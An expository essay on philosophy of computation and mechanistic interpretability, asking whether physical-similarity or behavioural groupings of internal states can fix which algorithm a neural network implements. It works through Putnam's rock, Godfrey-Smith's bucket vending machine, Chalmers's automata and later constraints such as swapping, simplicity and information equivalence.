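# Can grouping internal states by their behaviour show which algorithm a neural network's weights implement?

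## Functions, algorithms and the grouping of states

An algorithm is a procedure that turns an input into an output by definite steps. A mathematical function is only the pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever steps produce it. When a programmer writes a program, the steps can be read in the code. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on a large collection of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down how the finished network gets from input to output, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, try to recover the steps after training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one common picture, in which networks learn weights that implement algorithms, and these algorithms transform the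 network's internal values step by step.

Implementation is the relation between a physical system, or a network, and an algorithm it runs. Philosophers have argued about this relation for decades, mostly as it applies to brains and minds. Saying that a brain or a vending machine runs an algorithm requires grouping its many detailed physical states into the algorithm's few states. Some philosophers hold that the states in each group must be physically alike, not just lead to the same behaviour. It is much less clear whether that requirement can show which algorithm a trained network's weights implement.

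### One function, two algorithms

*Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) starts with a toy example of two algorithms. One doubles its input and then adds two, which gives 2x + 2. The other adds one and then doubles the sum, which gives 2(x + 1).

| Input x | Double: 2x | Then add two | Add one: x + 1 | Then double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
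| 4 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The two algorithms' intermediate results agree only at x = 1, but their outputs agree for every number, including numbers outside the table, so testing more inputs cannot distinguish them. Morrison also mentions a system that has only memorised the four answers. This system is easier to detect from its outputs, because it has no stored answer for 5.

The same problem arises in real networks. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of modular addition, or addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People might do it with simple carries. A small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and a table of correct sums would not have revealed it to them.

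According to Morrison, the standard proposal in both philosophy and interpretability is to look for corresponding parts. A network implements 2(x + 1) only if an intermediate part corresponds to x + 1, and it implements 2x + 2 only if an intermediate part corresponds to 2x. Morrison doubts that this will get far, because nobody has found such parts for the vast majority of networks. He would rather judge which algorithm a network implements by how quickly it learns related functions. The standard proposal is also incomplete in a way that more searching will not fix. A part that corresponds to x + 1 must be in a state that stands for 3 when the input is 2, and in a state that stands for 4 when the input is 3, but the proposal does not explain what makes a physical state stand for either number.

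### States defined by what they do

Functionalism is the doctrine that a mental state counts as a pain or a belief because of what it does in the system it belongs to, whatever that system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simplified account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause anxiety, wincing and a desire for it to stop. On this account, any state with those causes and effects is pain, whether it occurs in a human, a Martian or an android.

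Early functionalists borrowed from computing and described a mind by a machine table, a list of rules that each give the next state and the output for one state and one input. The table defines each state partly by its relations to the others, so a state is more than a disposition to behave. For example, believing that it will rain leads someone to pick up an umbrella only in combination with other states, such as wanting to stay dry. Defining states this way lets functionalists describe the steps inside a system as well as its behaviour.

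Multiple realizability is the thesis that one mental kind can occur in many distinct physical kinds. Hilary Putnam argued for it in 1967 on the grounds that many animals seem to feel pain, including some, such as octopuses, whose nervous systems differ widely from ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* also reports that Ned Block and Jerry Fodor compared mental kinds to mousetraps and valve lifters, which are functional kinds too. No single physical description covers all mousetraps. Algorithms are also multiply realizable, since one program can run on very different hardware.

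This thesis is easy to accept as long as the physical differences lie between systems. Terence Horgan went further and suggested that, for all anyone knows, one mental state might take radically different physical forms in a single person, even given the structure of that person's nervous system at a single moment. If that can happen, requiring the states in one group to be physically alike would exclude some genuine cases. Functionalism became attractive because it set physical likeness aside, and much of the difficulty with the requirement comes from bringing some of that likeness back.

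### Microstates and macrostates

A light switch is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Each time somebody turns it on, the metal contacts meet at a slightly different point and temperature, with a little more wear. A fully detailed physical state is a microstate. "On" is a macrostate, a set of microstates that we treat as one. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* uses the example of a switchboard, whose physical state is slightly different each time somebody sets it to "left". "Left" therefore names a class of states, and somebody has to say why they chose that class and not another.

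The usual definition of implementation includes this kind of grouping. On the simple mapping account, as *Computation in Context* (2024) states it, one groups a system's microphysical states into types and maps the types to the states of a computational model so that the system's transitions match the model's. By itself, the account does not restrict which microstates may share a type.

For a single switch, grouping by effect and grouping by physical make-up give the same result, because every microstate in which the lamp is lit is also one in which the contacts touch. The two groupings can differ for a staircase lamp with one switch at the bottom and one at the top. In a common wiring, the lamp is lit when both switches are up or both are down, and flipping either one puts it out. The settings up-up and down-down therefore have the same effect now and after any later sequence of flips, so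 grouping by effect puts them together. Grouping by physical likeness requires specifying which likeness counts, because the two settings differ in the position of every switch and in the wire that carries the current, but both have an unbroken path from the supply to the lamp.

### Weights, activations and layers

A simple neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total. Training sets the constants too, so we can count them as weights. A common rule is the ReLU function, max(0, n), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network's activations are the values its units produce for a given input.

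Two networks, each with a single hidden unit (a unit between input and output), are enough to illustrate Morrison's pair. In each network, h is the activation of the hidden unit.

- Network A: h = max(0, x + 1), and the output is 2h.
- Network B: h = max(0, 2x), and the output is h + 2.

For the input 3, network A computes h = 4 and network B computes h = 6, and both output 8. Their outputs match for every input of zero or more but differ for negative inputs. At x = −0.5, network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 2, because the ReLU in B sets the negative value to zero. A claim that two networks behave alike must therefore specify the range of inputs it covers.

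The trained networks in Morrison's own examples have hidden layers of eight, four and eight units, so each input produces twenty hidden activations. These come from 72 connection weights that nobody chose for their meaning. A network's microstate is the exact list of its activation values on an input. Unlike the light switch, a network given the same input twice has the same microstate, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware, so the variety that needs grouping comes mainly from different inputs.

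A network's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The 1 that network A adds to its input is the same for every input, so it cannot be a state that an algorithm passes through. The states that change are the activations, and the weights determine the transitions between them. The last step takes any value of h to 2h in network A and to h + 2 in network B, including values that no test input has produced. A claim that certain weights implement an algorithm is therefore about a whole family of transitions, and a single run shows only one member of it. This fits how philosophers describe computation. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats a computational model as an abstract description of a system that reliably conforms to instructions for moving between states, and a system that conformed only once would not be reliable in that sense. In a layered network, each layer has its own weights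 and so its own transitions. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item, comes closer to a machine table because it applies the same weights at every step.

### What can be behaviourally equivalent

Two things are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Arguments about networks easily go wrong when it is unclear which things are being called equivalent.

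Whole systems, including neural networks, can be equivalent. An extreme example from philosophy is Blockhead, a being whose body an enormous lookup table controls. *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, by Pelczar, describes a version in which a computer finds the incoming sensory signal in a spreadsheet, sends the body the signal listed beside it, and then opens the sheet that the entry names. The sheets are filled in so that the body acts exactly as the original brain would have made it act. Functionalists disagree about whether Blockhead has a mind. Most hold that internal wiring matters, which in a neural network means the hidden layers. A minority, including Pelczar, count only inputs and outputs, and so grant Blockhead a mind. But neither side thinks that the lookup table and the brain take the same steps, so the question about algorithms would remain even if Pelczar were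 right about the mind.

Different weight settings can also be equivalent within one network design. Suppose the weight and constant that feed network A's hidden unit are doubled, and the weight that leaves it is halved. Now h = max(0, 2x + 2) and the output is h. The output is unchanged for every input, because max(0, 2n) is twice max(0, n) even when n is negative. Any other positive factor would also work, so infinitely many weight settings give the same function. For the input 3, the hidden activation is now 8 instead of 4. This can be read as x + 1 on a doubled scale, or as the final output already computed at the hidden unit.

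The most important equivalence for grouping is between internal states of a single network. Two activation states are equivalent if the rest of the network, starting from either, gives the same output now and after any further inputs. In a network that takes one input and answers once, two states are equivalent if they lead to the same answer. We then can't learn anything about the network's steps from grouping by behaviour, because at every layer of every network that computes a given function, two inputs fall into the same group exactly when the function gives them the same output. For recurrent networks, we have to compare the outputs after every possible continuation of the sequence, but which sequences belong together still depends only on the function. For inputs from zero up, network A and network B group their inputs identically.

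### The similarity requirement

Schiller calls grouping states by their inputs and outputs alone "behaviorism at the level of states". He is worried by triviality arguments, according to which almost any system implements almost any algorithm under so loose a rule. He quotes Peter Godfrey-Smith's call for some constraint on which physical states may be grouped together, and points out that the constraint cannot be exact physical identity, since then nothing would count as a computer. The states have to be similar enough in some defensible respect. Under this similarity requirement, microstates may belong to the same macrostate only if they are physically alike as well as behaviourally equivalent. Schiller applies his version only within a given system, so silicon and a machine made of tin cans and string could still implement the same algorithm. This restriction does not answer Horgan, whose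 case concerns a single nervous system.

For networks, "physically alike" has to mean something like "similar in activations". Suppose two researchers agree about everything a network outputs but disagree about which algorithm it implements. Each groups the activation states so that the network's transitions match their preferred algorithm. Requiring grouped states to be physically alike would settle the dispute if only one grouping met the requirement, under a measure of similarity that neither researcher had picked to suit the result. It would not settle the dispute if both groupings passed, if both failed, or if another equally reasonable measure changed which one passed.

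Even Network A's hidden activations fit more than one algorithm. On the inputs 1 to 4 they are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the natural reading is that they stand for x + 1. But they can also be read as standing for 2, 4, 6 and 8, following the simple rule 2h − 2, where h is the activation. On that reading the network computes 2x + 2 by doubling the input and then adding two, and all four inputs fit. The similarity requirement doesn't rule this out, because each macrostate contains just one microstate, which is certainly like itself. The requirement can only rule out a reading where a macrostate groups several different activation patterns, as it would in a network that reports whether two items match and has to treat a pair of cats and a pair of dogs as the same case.

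## Why shared behaviour alone makes implementation too easy

Some philosophers want grouped states to be physically similar because the usual definition of implementation is too permissive. If any states can be grouped together, a bucket of water can count as a vending machine. Schiller quotes Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 version of this definition, called the simple mapping criterion. It concerns a finite-state automaton, which is a machine table with finitely many states, inputs and outputs. Each rule in the table is a transition (S, I) → (S′, O), from a state and an input to the next state and the output.

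A physical system implements the automaton during some period if at least one mapping M from its physical states, inputs and outputs to the automaton's passes a test for every transition in the table. If the system were in a physical state that M assigns to S and received a physical input that M assigns to I, it would have to move to a state that M assigns to S′ and give an output that M assigns to O. M must pass this test even for transitions that never happen during the period, but there are no other restrictions on it.

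### From a pail to a rock with a watch

Ian Hinckfuss raised the problem in the 1970s. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes his example, a bucket of water in the sun, which has the functional organisation of a human being if one groups its states suitably. John Searle later made a similar claim about his office wall and the word processor WordStar. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out that a sceptic can reasonably ask to see the grouping. Putnam had already given a method for constructing one in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*.

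His example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and other outside influences keep changing the rock's microscopic state, so it never returns to exactly the same one. Its states therefore form seven sets that don't overlap, s₁ to s₇, one for each minute. Suppose an automaton with no inputs alternates between A and B. If we group s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ as A and the others as B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs.

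Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that such a grouping fits only one run. A system that implements the table should move reliably from state A to B, however it got into A and even if its surroundings had been slightly different. The table may also contain transitions that the run never used. If the run never enters C or D, Putnam's grouping assigns them no physical states, even if the table includes C → D and D → C.

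Chalmers then showed that a system can meet both demands with just a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial is any part that stays where somebody sets it. We write the system's state as [clock, dial]. We group the odd and even clock states as A and B when the dial is at 1, and as C and D when it is at 2. If somebody had set the dial to 2, the system would have alternated between C and D, as the table requires. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial, so a rock with a wristwatch strapped to it implements every automaton that has no inputs.

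### Inputs, memories and separate parts

Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing minds, since their states never branch. Putnam argued for a weaker result about automata with inputs, that any system that produces the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with that behaviour. If so, having a certain functional organisation would just mean behaving in a certain way, and functionalism would reduce to behaviourism.

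Putnam's grouping also ignores inputs that the system could have received but didn't, and Chalmers found a way to repair this too. Suppose the system has an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a recorder would. Each physical state then has only one possible input history. We can run the automaton on paper through that history and group the physical state under the formal state that the automaton reaches. These assignments never conflict, because each physical state gets only one. A dial supplies physical states for any formal states that no input sequence reaches.

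Chalmers illustrates the result with two machines. The first outputs 0 whatever it receives. The second tests whether each number it receives is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine is given a recorder and a dial, it implements the second. A recurrent network also has an input memory if its activations differ after every input sequence. Under the simple mapping criterion, such a network implements any automaton that has the right outputs and whose states can all be reached by some input sequence.

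Chalmers's solution was to describe states as having parts. The state of a combinatorial state automaton is a list of values [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and its table specifies how each value depends on the previous values and the input. Each value must correspond to a distinct physical region of the system, and the system must follow the table for every combination of values. The simple input memory does not meet these conditions. Suppose three regions each keep their own record. The table will usually make the next value of S¹ depend on S² and S³, but the first region's record contains nothing about the other two. Every region would therefore have to copy all three records at every step. The records would triple in length each time, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer, which is more than any physical system could store.

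Chalmers was still unhappy that such a system is logically possible. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each formal transition, but left the details open. Requiring separate parts also doesn't help in the smallest cases. Network A has only one part, its single hidden unit, so the requirement can't determine whether that unit's activation stands for x + 1 or for 2x.

### A drinks machine in fifteen states

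Godfrey-Smith's example is a vending machine that sells drinks for 15 cents and takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins. It has three states, because it can be holding nothing, 5 cents or 10 cents towards the next drink.

| State | Coin | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5c | 5c held | Nothing |
| Empty | 10c | 10c held | Nothing |
| 5c held | 5c | 10c held | Nothing |
| 5c held | 10c | Empty | Drink |
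| 10c held | 5c | Empty | Drink |
| 10c held | 10c | Empty | Drink and 5c change |

These six transitions are the whole automaton. A physical machine that follows them goes through many more states, because each coin leaves it a little more worn and with more money in the cash box. Schiller follows every possible sequence of up to three coins, which gives one starting state, two states after one coin, four after two and eight after three. He sorts these fifteen states into three sets.

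| Formal state | Physical states, with the coins that lead to them |
|---|---|
| Empty | P1 (none), P5 (5, 10), P6 (10, 5), P7 (10, 10), P8 (5, 5, 5), P9 (5, 5, 10) |
| 5c held | P2 (5), P10 (5, 10, 5), P12 (10, 5, 5), P14 (10, 10, 5) |
| 10c held | P3 (10), P4 (5, 5), P11 (5, 10, 10), P13 (10, 5, 10), P15 (10, 10, 10) |

Each formal state is now a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or", so the machine holds 5 cents if it is in P2 or P10 or P12 or P14. We can check the grouping by following single coins. A 5-cent coin takes the machine from P1 to P2, P5 to P10, P6 to P12 and P7 to P14, so it always leads from an "empty" state to a "5c held" state. The three-coin sequences contain fourteen single-coin steps, which all fit the table of transitions but don't test every transition equally. P2 is the only "5c held" state that receives another coin, so P10, P12 and P14 belong with it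 only because of what they would do with a fourth coin.

Grouping by future behaviour gives exactly these three sets, but the simple mapping criterion also accepts other groupings. For example, a four-state automaton could produce the same outputs while distinguishing 10 cents received as one coin from 10 cents received as two. P4 would then form its own group, and P3, P11, P13 and P15 would form another. A machine that enters a different physical state after each sequence of coins implements both the three-state and the four-state automaton.

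Chalmers points out that any two automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common simpler one, so if only the simpler automaton matters to having a mind, two systems that behave alike must be mentally alike too. Similarly, if we always identified a network's algorithm with the simplest automaton that fits, two networks could never compute the same function by different steps.

### The same machine in a bucket

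Godfrey-Smith then replaces the interior of the machine with a bucket of sea water. Each coin the customer drops in leaves the water in a new state and makes ripples, which disturb the air above the surface in a way that depends on the coin and on the water's previous state. He assumes that coins of the same value are physically very similar and that customers drop them in a uniform way. The designer only has to add an output device that detects each disturbance and responds to it.

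| Coins so far | Ripple | Response of the output device |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Nothing |
| 10 | 2 | Nothing |
| 5, 5 | 3 | Nothing |
| 5, 10 | 4 | Drink |
| 10, 5 | 5 | Drink |
| 10, 10 | 6 | Drink and 5c change |

A designer who knew enough about the water could extend this list to any number of coins. The bucket would then behave like the drinks machine, and its states would fall into the same three sets as the fifteen above. Godfrey-Smith uses the term "transducer layer" for the parts between a system and its surroundings, such as the retina in humans. He argues that, with the right transducers, any sufficiently complex physical system could duplicate the behaviour of an intelligent agent.

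### Testing the argument

The argument has four premises.

1. A physical system is never in exactly the same state twice.
2. Each formal state therefore corresponds to a disjunction of physical states.
3. Only dispositions, meaning what a state would do given each input, limit which physical states a disjunction may contain.
4. Changing a system's input and output devices does not change what its interior is.

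Together they imply that the water in an ordinary bucket, like the water in the converted one, has the functional organisation of a drinks machine. Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, summarises the triviality arguments as a dilemma in which the functional descriptions of mainstream functionalism either apply trivially to any complex system or only describe behaviour.

Chalmers accepts that ordinary systems don't repeat their exact states, although he notes that outside influences could cancel out. A network's activations do repeat, but the argument only requires them to vary between inputs.

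Defining a state as a disjunction of physical states is not a problem in itself. Sprevak observes that legitimate physical properties, such as a rock's thermal energy, also cover many unconnected microstates, and so do the states of electronic computers. Putnam's critics often complain that his groups are unnatural. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would answer Putnam's argument, so he looks for the fault in the transitions between states.

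Chalmers's combinatorial automata restrict grouping by dispositions alone, but Godfrey-Smith argued that a similar triviality argument still works despite this restriction. Chalmers answered with a stronger reading of the combinatorial condition. Every physical state grouped under one value of one part must work with every physical state grouped under each value of the other parts, even in combinations that never arise. Godfrey-Smith replied that this is too strict for a system that ages, because the system would have to behave properly with one part in a state typical of its youth and the others in states typical of its old age. Surely a system can keep implementing one automaton as it develops without meeting that condition.

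That reply has less force for a trained network, because its weights are fixed and its parts do not age. The stronger reading may still be too demanding for such a network, because some combinations of activations never occur on any real input, and training has never adjusted the weights to handle them.

The condition that each part occupy its own region also has problems. Sprevak points out that a computer can store several values in one place, for example as signals at different frequencies. Chalmers himself mentions virtual memory, which moves a value from one location to another. A network that spread two variables across the same hidden units would also fail the condition.

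Sprevak also argues that the condition does not exclude even trivial systems. He divides a rock into adjoining regions, applies Putnam's recipe to each, and treats whatever crosses the borders as inputs and outputs. He says it is not hard to make the resulting transitions hold for cases that never occur. This looks harder than he allows, because each region would have to respond correctly to every combination of its neighbours' states. The same requirement made the records in Chalmers's example triple at every step.

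The premise about input and output devices is the weakest. Nobody has altered the water, but much of the computation happens in the output device, which needs a separate entry for every ripple. That means 14 entries for sequences of up to three coins and 2,097,150 for up to twenty. The device has no memory and responds only to the latest ripple, so the water has to keep the different histories apart, much as Chalmers's recorder does. The device then treats some of those histories alike. In an ordinary drinks machine, the interior both separates histories and groups them. If the part that releases the drinks were disconnected, a lever inside could still reach the same position after 5 and 10 cents as after 10 and 5.

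One could also exclude the bucket by requiring the inputs and outputs to be of a specific physical type. Shagrir objects that a robot with metal arms could then never run the same computation as a human. Sprevak adds that even strict conditions on inputs and outputs do not determine the internal structure, which is where rival claims about a network's algorithm differ.

### Physical likeness and its price

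Comparing lever positions already relies on physical similarity. In a passage that Shagrir quotes, Godfrey-Smith suggests that an automaton's variables should correspond to independent parts of the system, and that the microstates of a part that are grouped together should "be physically similar". Because this condition applies to the states of parts, two total states of a drinks machine may differ a great deal, for instance in the contents of the cash box, as long as the lever is in a similar position in both. Schiller's swapping constraint, which requires that grouped states be able to take each other's places, is one attempt to say how similar they must be.

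The similarity requirement would exclude the bucket, unless the water turned out to have something in common in P1, P5 and P6 that it lacks in P2 and P3. But the requirement only forbids grouping unlike states and doesn't require grouping similar ones. Suppose coins pile up in the cash box in the order they arrive. In P3, P11, P13 and P15 the top coin is a 10-cent piece, and in P4 it is a 5-cent piece. Someone who groups states by the lever and the top coin together can defend the four-state automaton, because the states in every group are physically similar. To exclude that reading, we would have to require that the top coin affect what the machine does next. Chalmers considered a condition of causal relevance but was not sure it would work, partly because of machines like the prime tester, whose complex calculations don't affect the output.

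Matthias Scheutz proposed grouping physical states in advance. On his account, as Shagrir describes it, implementation is relative to a chosen physical theory, such as circuit theory, that already sorts physical states into types. Engineers can choose a theory to suit their purposes, but functionalists can't, because choosing one grouping for people and another for rocks on the grounds that only people have minds would be circular. In neural networks, the activations are an obvious level of description, but they don't come already sorted into types.

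Shagrir accepts Godfrey-Smith's conditions and still finds two computations in one device. The device takes two input voltages and produces one output voltage. Voltages from 0 to 2.5 are low, 2.5 to 5 are middle, and 5 to 10 are high. Two low inputs give a low output, two high inputs give a high output, and any other pair gives a middle output. If only high counts as 1, the device is an AND gate, which outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. If middle and high both count as 1, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Each group is an unbroken range of voltages, so neither reading depends on grouping unlike states together.

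We can settle this case by agreeing on what the outputs mean. If the device controls a lamp that lights only above 5 volts, and a lit lamp means 1, the device is an AND gate. The same threshold applies to gates further inside only if all the gates use the same code, as they do in Shagrir's examples. Hidden units in a network needn't share a code, because we can rescale each one separately, as with network A.

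Godfrey-Smith recognises that limits on grouping have a drawback for functionalists. Many of them value the autonomy of functional description, the idea that we can describe how a system is organised without committing ourselves to its physical make-up. Functionalists often want a weak criterion for implementation for this reason. The similarity requirement removes some of this autonomy even within a single system. A drinks machine might register one 10-cent coin with a lever and two 5-cent coins with an electric charge. It sells drinks faultlessly, and its owner would say that it holds 10 cents in both cases. Under the similarity requirement, the owner's three-state description captures only the machine's behaviour, and the automaton the machine implements has four states.

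## What "physically similar" could mean

A lever position and an electric charge are clearly not physically similar, so the drinks machine that uses both is an easy case. Most cases are harder, because any two positions of one lever differ a little and any two states of a bucket of water have something in common. Anyone who requires grouped states to be physically similar therefore has to say which differences count. Philosophers have proposed several answers, which don't always agree about the drinks machine and the bucket.

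### Closeness on a physical measure

The simplest proposal measures similarity by distance. We choose a physical quantity, such as position or voltage, and count two states as similar if their values of that quantity are close. Suppose the ordinary drinks machine has a lever with three stops 10 millimetres apart, and wear shifts the lever by a small fraction of a millimetre. The states in which the machine holds 5 cents are then very close together and far from the others.

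Other quantities give other results. If coins weigh in proportion to their value, the weight of the coins inside depends on the machine's net takings, meaning the money it has received less the change it has paid out. For the fifteen states that up to three coins can produce, the two measures compare like this:

| Formal state | Lever | Net takings |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | First stop | 0c or 15c |
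| 5c held | Second stop | 5c or 20c |
| 10c held | Third stop | 10c or 25c |

The state after three 5-cent coins (P8, with takings of 15 cents) is closer in weight to the state after one 10-cent coin (P3, with 10 cents) than to the starting state (P1, with nothing). But P8 and P1 are both "empty" and P3 is not, so the grouping fails if we weigh the coins, even though it passes if we measure the lever.

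Grouping states by closeness also requires a cut-off, and a cut-off doesn't always produce separate groups. One state can be close enough to a second, and the second to a third, even if the first and third are too far apart. Engineers avoid this by leaving gaps between groups. As André Curtis-Trudel explains in *Computation in Context*, modern digital circuits have two stable states, one near 0 volts and one near 2 or 3 volts, and the usual way of grouping their states leaves out everything in between. Nobody designs such gaps into a trained network's activations.

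One obvious quantity to measure in the bucket is the shape of the ripples. Schiller points out that any similarity between ripples comes from the coin. Ripples 2, 4 and 6 in the earlier list all follow a 10-cent coin, so they probably resemble one another, but the output device responds to them with nothing, a drink, and a drink with change, respectively. Grouping the water's states by ripple shape therefore groups them by the latest coin rather than by the money held, which is what distinguishes the vending automaton's states.

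### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis held that only some properties make the things that share them alike, and he called these natural. Two particles with the same charge are alike in this sense, but two objects that are each "either red or more than a mile from Paris" need not be. Lewis thought that the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions are in terms of these.

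On this reading, grouped states must share a reasonably natural property. "The lever is at the second stop" is a more natural description than "P2 or P10 or P12 or P14", even though both pick out the same four states. Nobody has a comparable description of what the water's "5c held" states have in common, apart from how the output device will respond later. The bucket therefore fails this requirement until somebody finds one.

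The verdict on the drinks machine is less certain than it looks, because a definition of "the lever is at the second stop" in terms of fundamental particles would be enormously long. The property is natural only in comparison with less natural ones. Chalmers considered a naturalness constraint on groups of states and left the matter open. Schiller presents his proposal as a way to fill in the details.

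### Exchanging one state for another

The swapping constraint uses a contingency tree, a diagram that branches at every input and shows each state that the system could reach. Two physical states of a system count as the same computational state only if they meet two conditions:

- (a) Both map to that computational state under the simple mapping criterion.
- (b) If the two states changed places in the system, the internal organisation of the contingency tree would stay the same.

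We can try this on two of the drinks machine's "empty" states. P6 follows a 10-cent and a 5-cent coin, and P8 follows three 5-cent coins. If we swapped them, the machine would enter P8 after the 10-cent and 5-cent coins. Another 5-cent coin would still take it to a "5c held" state, and every later branch would run as before.

Schiller imposes the constraint because he thinks a state that performs a function should be able to perform it anywhere in the system. He compares this to replacing a logic gate in a computer, which keeps running if the new gate is similar enough but may crash if it is very different.

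He distinguishes two readings of clause (b). The weak reading allows someone to adjust the input and output devices after the exchange. The bucket would satisfy that reading, because a designer could always write a new list of responses to the ripples. He therefore adopts the strong reading, which forbids such adjustments.

Even the strong reading probably doesn't exclude the bucket. Schiller considers the objection that any two states which meet clause (a) automatically meet clause (b). He replies that swapping two states of the water changes the ripples, so somebody would have to redo the mapping from ripples to outputs. But suppose P3 and P4 are swapped, so that a single 10-cent coin now leaves the water in the state that two 5-cent coins used to produce. If the customer then adds a 5-cent coin, the water makes the ripple that normally follows three 5-cent coins. The output device already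 lists a drink for that ripple, which is the correct response. The device fails only when the water makes a ripple that belongs to a longer sequence than the list covers, which happens at the customer's third coin if the list covers three coins, and later if the list is longer.

Schiller could reply that the ripples have changed, whatever the device does with them. In a footnote he suggests that the original mapping determines how finely we describe a system's outputs. On that view, an exchange alters the bucket's outputs, which are ripples, but not the drinks machine's, which are drinks. Yet the bucket with its output device also delivers drinks, and the drinks machine makes slightly different noises each time. The verdict therefore depends on where we decide the output begins, which the swapping constraint doesn't specify.

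In the machine with a lever and an electric charge, the two "10c held" states pass the swapping test although they are physically unlike. If they changed places as wholes, the customer would notice nothing. Schiller's claim that interchangeable states will have to be relatively similar therefore doesn't follow for total states, because each total state includes its own causes of future behaviour.

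In a simple layered network, each later layer receives only the activations of the layer before it. So if two complete lists of activations in one layer lead to the same answer, replacing one with the other can never change the answer, however different the lists are.

Exchanging only part of a state is a more demanding test. If we moved the lever to another position but left the charge alone, the machine could go wrong. Researchers do exchange parts of networks' activation states in this way. But this requires choosing the parts, and it brings the test close to Chalmers's strict condition that the states of separate parts must work in every combination.

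### Short rules

Some philosophers restrict the mapping instead of the states. In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, Millhouse (2019) treats an interpretation of a physical system as a pair of functions, one that maps the system's states to the states of an abstract machine and one that maps the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. True claims about what the machine would do in merely possible cases must correspond to true claims about what the system would do. Among interpretations that meet this condition, Millhouse prefers simpler ones, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the interpretation.

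The program for the drinks machine is short because it only reads the position of the lever, and it is just as short after a thousand coins. The obvious program for the bucket is a list with an entry for every history, and the list roughly doubles in length with each additional coin.

Chalmers's recorder does better than the bucket. If it stores the coins in order, a short rule gives the money held after any sequence: start at zero, add each coin in turn, and go back to zero whenever the total reaches 15 cents or more. The recorder does no vending, since the rule does all the arithmetic. Millhouse partly answers cases like this in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), where his criterion compares the length of an interpretation with the complexity of the abstract machine. A rule that contains the machine's whole program will be about as long as the program, so it should do badly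 by that comparison.

In the same paper, Millhouse responds to the computer scientist David Joslin, who objected that ordinary features of computers, such as virtual memory, make the mappings for real software very complicated. Millhouse thinks Joslin overstates the complexity. He also treats implementation as a matter of degree, so a computer can still implement a program to some degree even if the mapping is complicated.

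Simplicity favours one reading of network A, whereas the similarity requirement did not. The hidden activation h equals x + 1, so reading it as x + 1 needs no conversion, while reading it as 2x needs the longer rule 2h − 2. But in the rescaled version of network A, which computes the same function, h is 2x + 2. There, h can be read as the final answer without conversion, while x + 1 needs h/2 and 2x needs h − 2. These rules are also so short that the choice of programming language could reverse their order by length. Changing the language alters program lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a long program but can easily outweigh a difference of two symbols.

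### Equal information

Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, summarise another restriction, which they call the robust mapping account. Its central condition, physical-computational equivalence, requires the changing physical states to carry exactly the same information about the computation as the formal states they map to. Anderson and Piccinini use this condition to decide which microstates may be grouped together.

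Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, a review of their book, sets out four criteria:

- The mapping connects physical elements to computational ones, and the system's lawful dynamics generate the computation's dynamics.
- Every formal transition corresponds to at least one lawful physical change.
- The physical states and the formal states carry equal information.
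- An agent can use the system for a computational purpose.

A computational description is weak if it meets only the first two conditions, robust if it also meets the third, and strong if it meets the fourth as well. Anderson and Piccinini judge that a construction in the style of Chalmers's argument gives only a weak description, because the information on the two sides doesn't match.

In the vending example, the formal state "10c held" doesn't determine whether the automaton was in "5c held" just before. But if every sequence of coins leaves the water in a different state, the water's exact state determines this and every earlier step. The bucket fails because the water carries too much information about the computation.

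But if we apply the condition literally, the ordinary drinks machine fails too. If the coins lie in the cash box in the order they arrived, the machine's total state also reveals its whole history. The machine passes if we consider only the lever, and Kersten's statement of the account allows the mapping to use subsystems. Even then, we have to ignore tiny differences in wear, which might reveal how many coins have passed through. The condition is therefore useful for checking a grouping once somebody has chosen which part of the system to consider and how large a difference to ignore.

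The same choice arises in networks, such as the one that reports whether two items match. If a layer's activations still distinguish a pair of cats from a pair of dogs, they carry more information about the earlier steps than the formal state "the two items match" does. One part of the layer could still implement an algorithm, but we would need a reason to look at that part.

### Dedicated parts

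In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Derek Shiller (2026) sets a requirement for a system's hardware parts instead of its states. On his account, a system is enbrained to the degree that specific pieces of hardware perform the major parts of its algorithm. Each piece must keep doing the same job over time, without doing many very different jobs or serving other systems. Derek Shiller is a different philosopher from Henry Ian Schiller, who proposed the swapping constraint.

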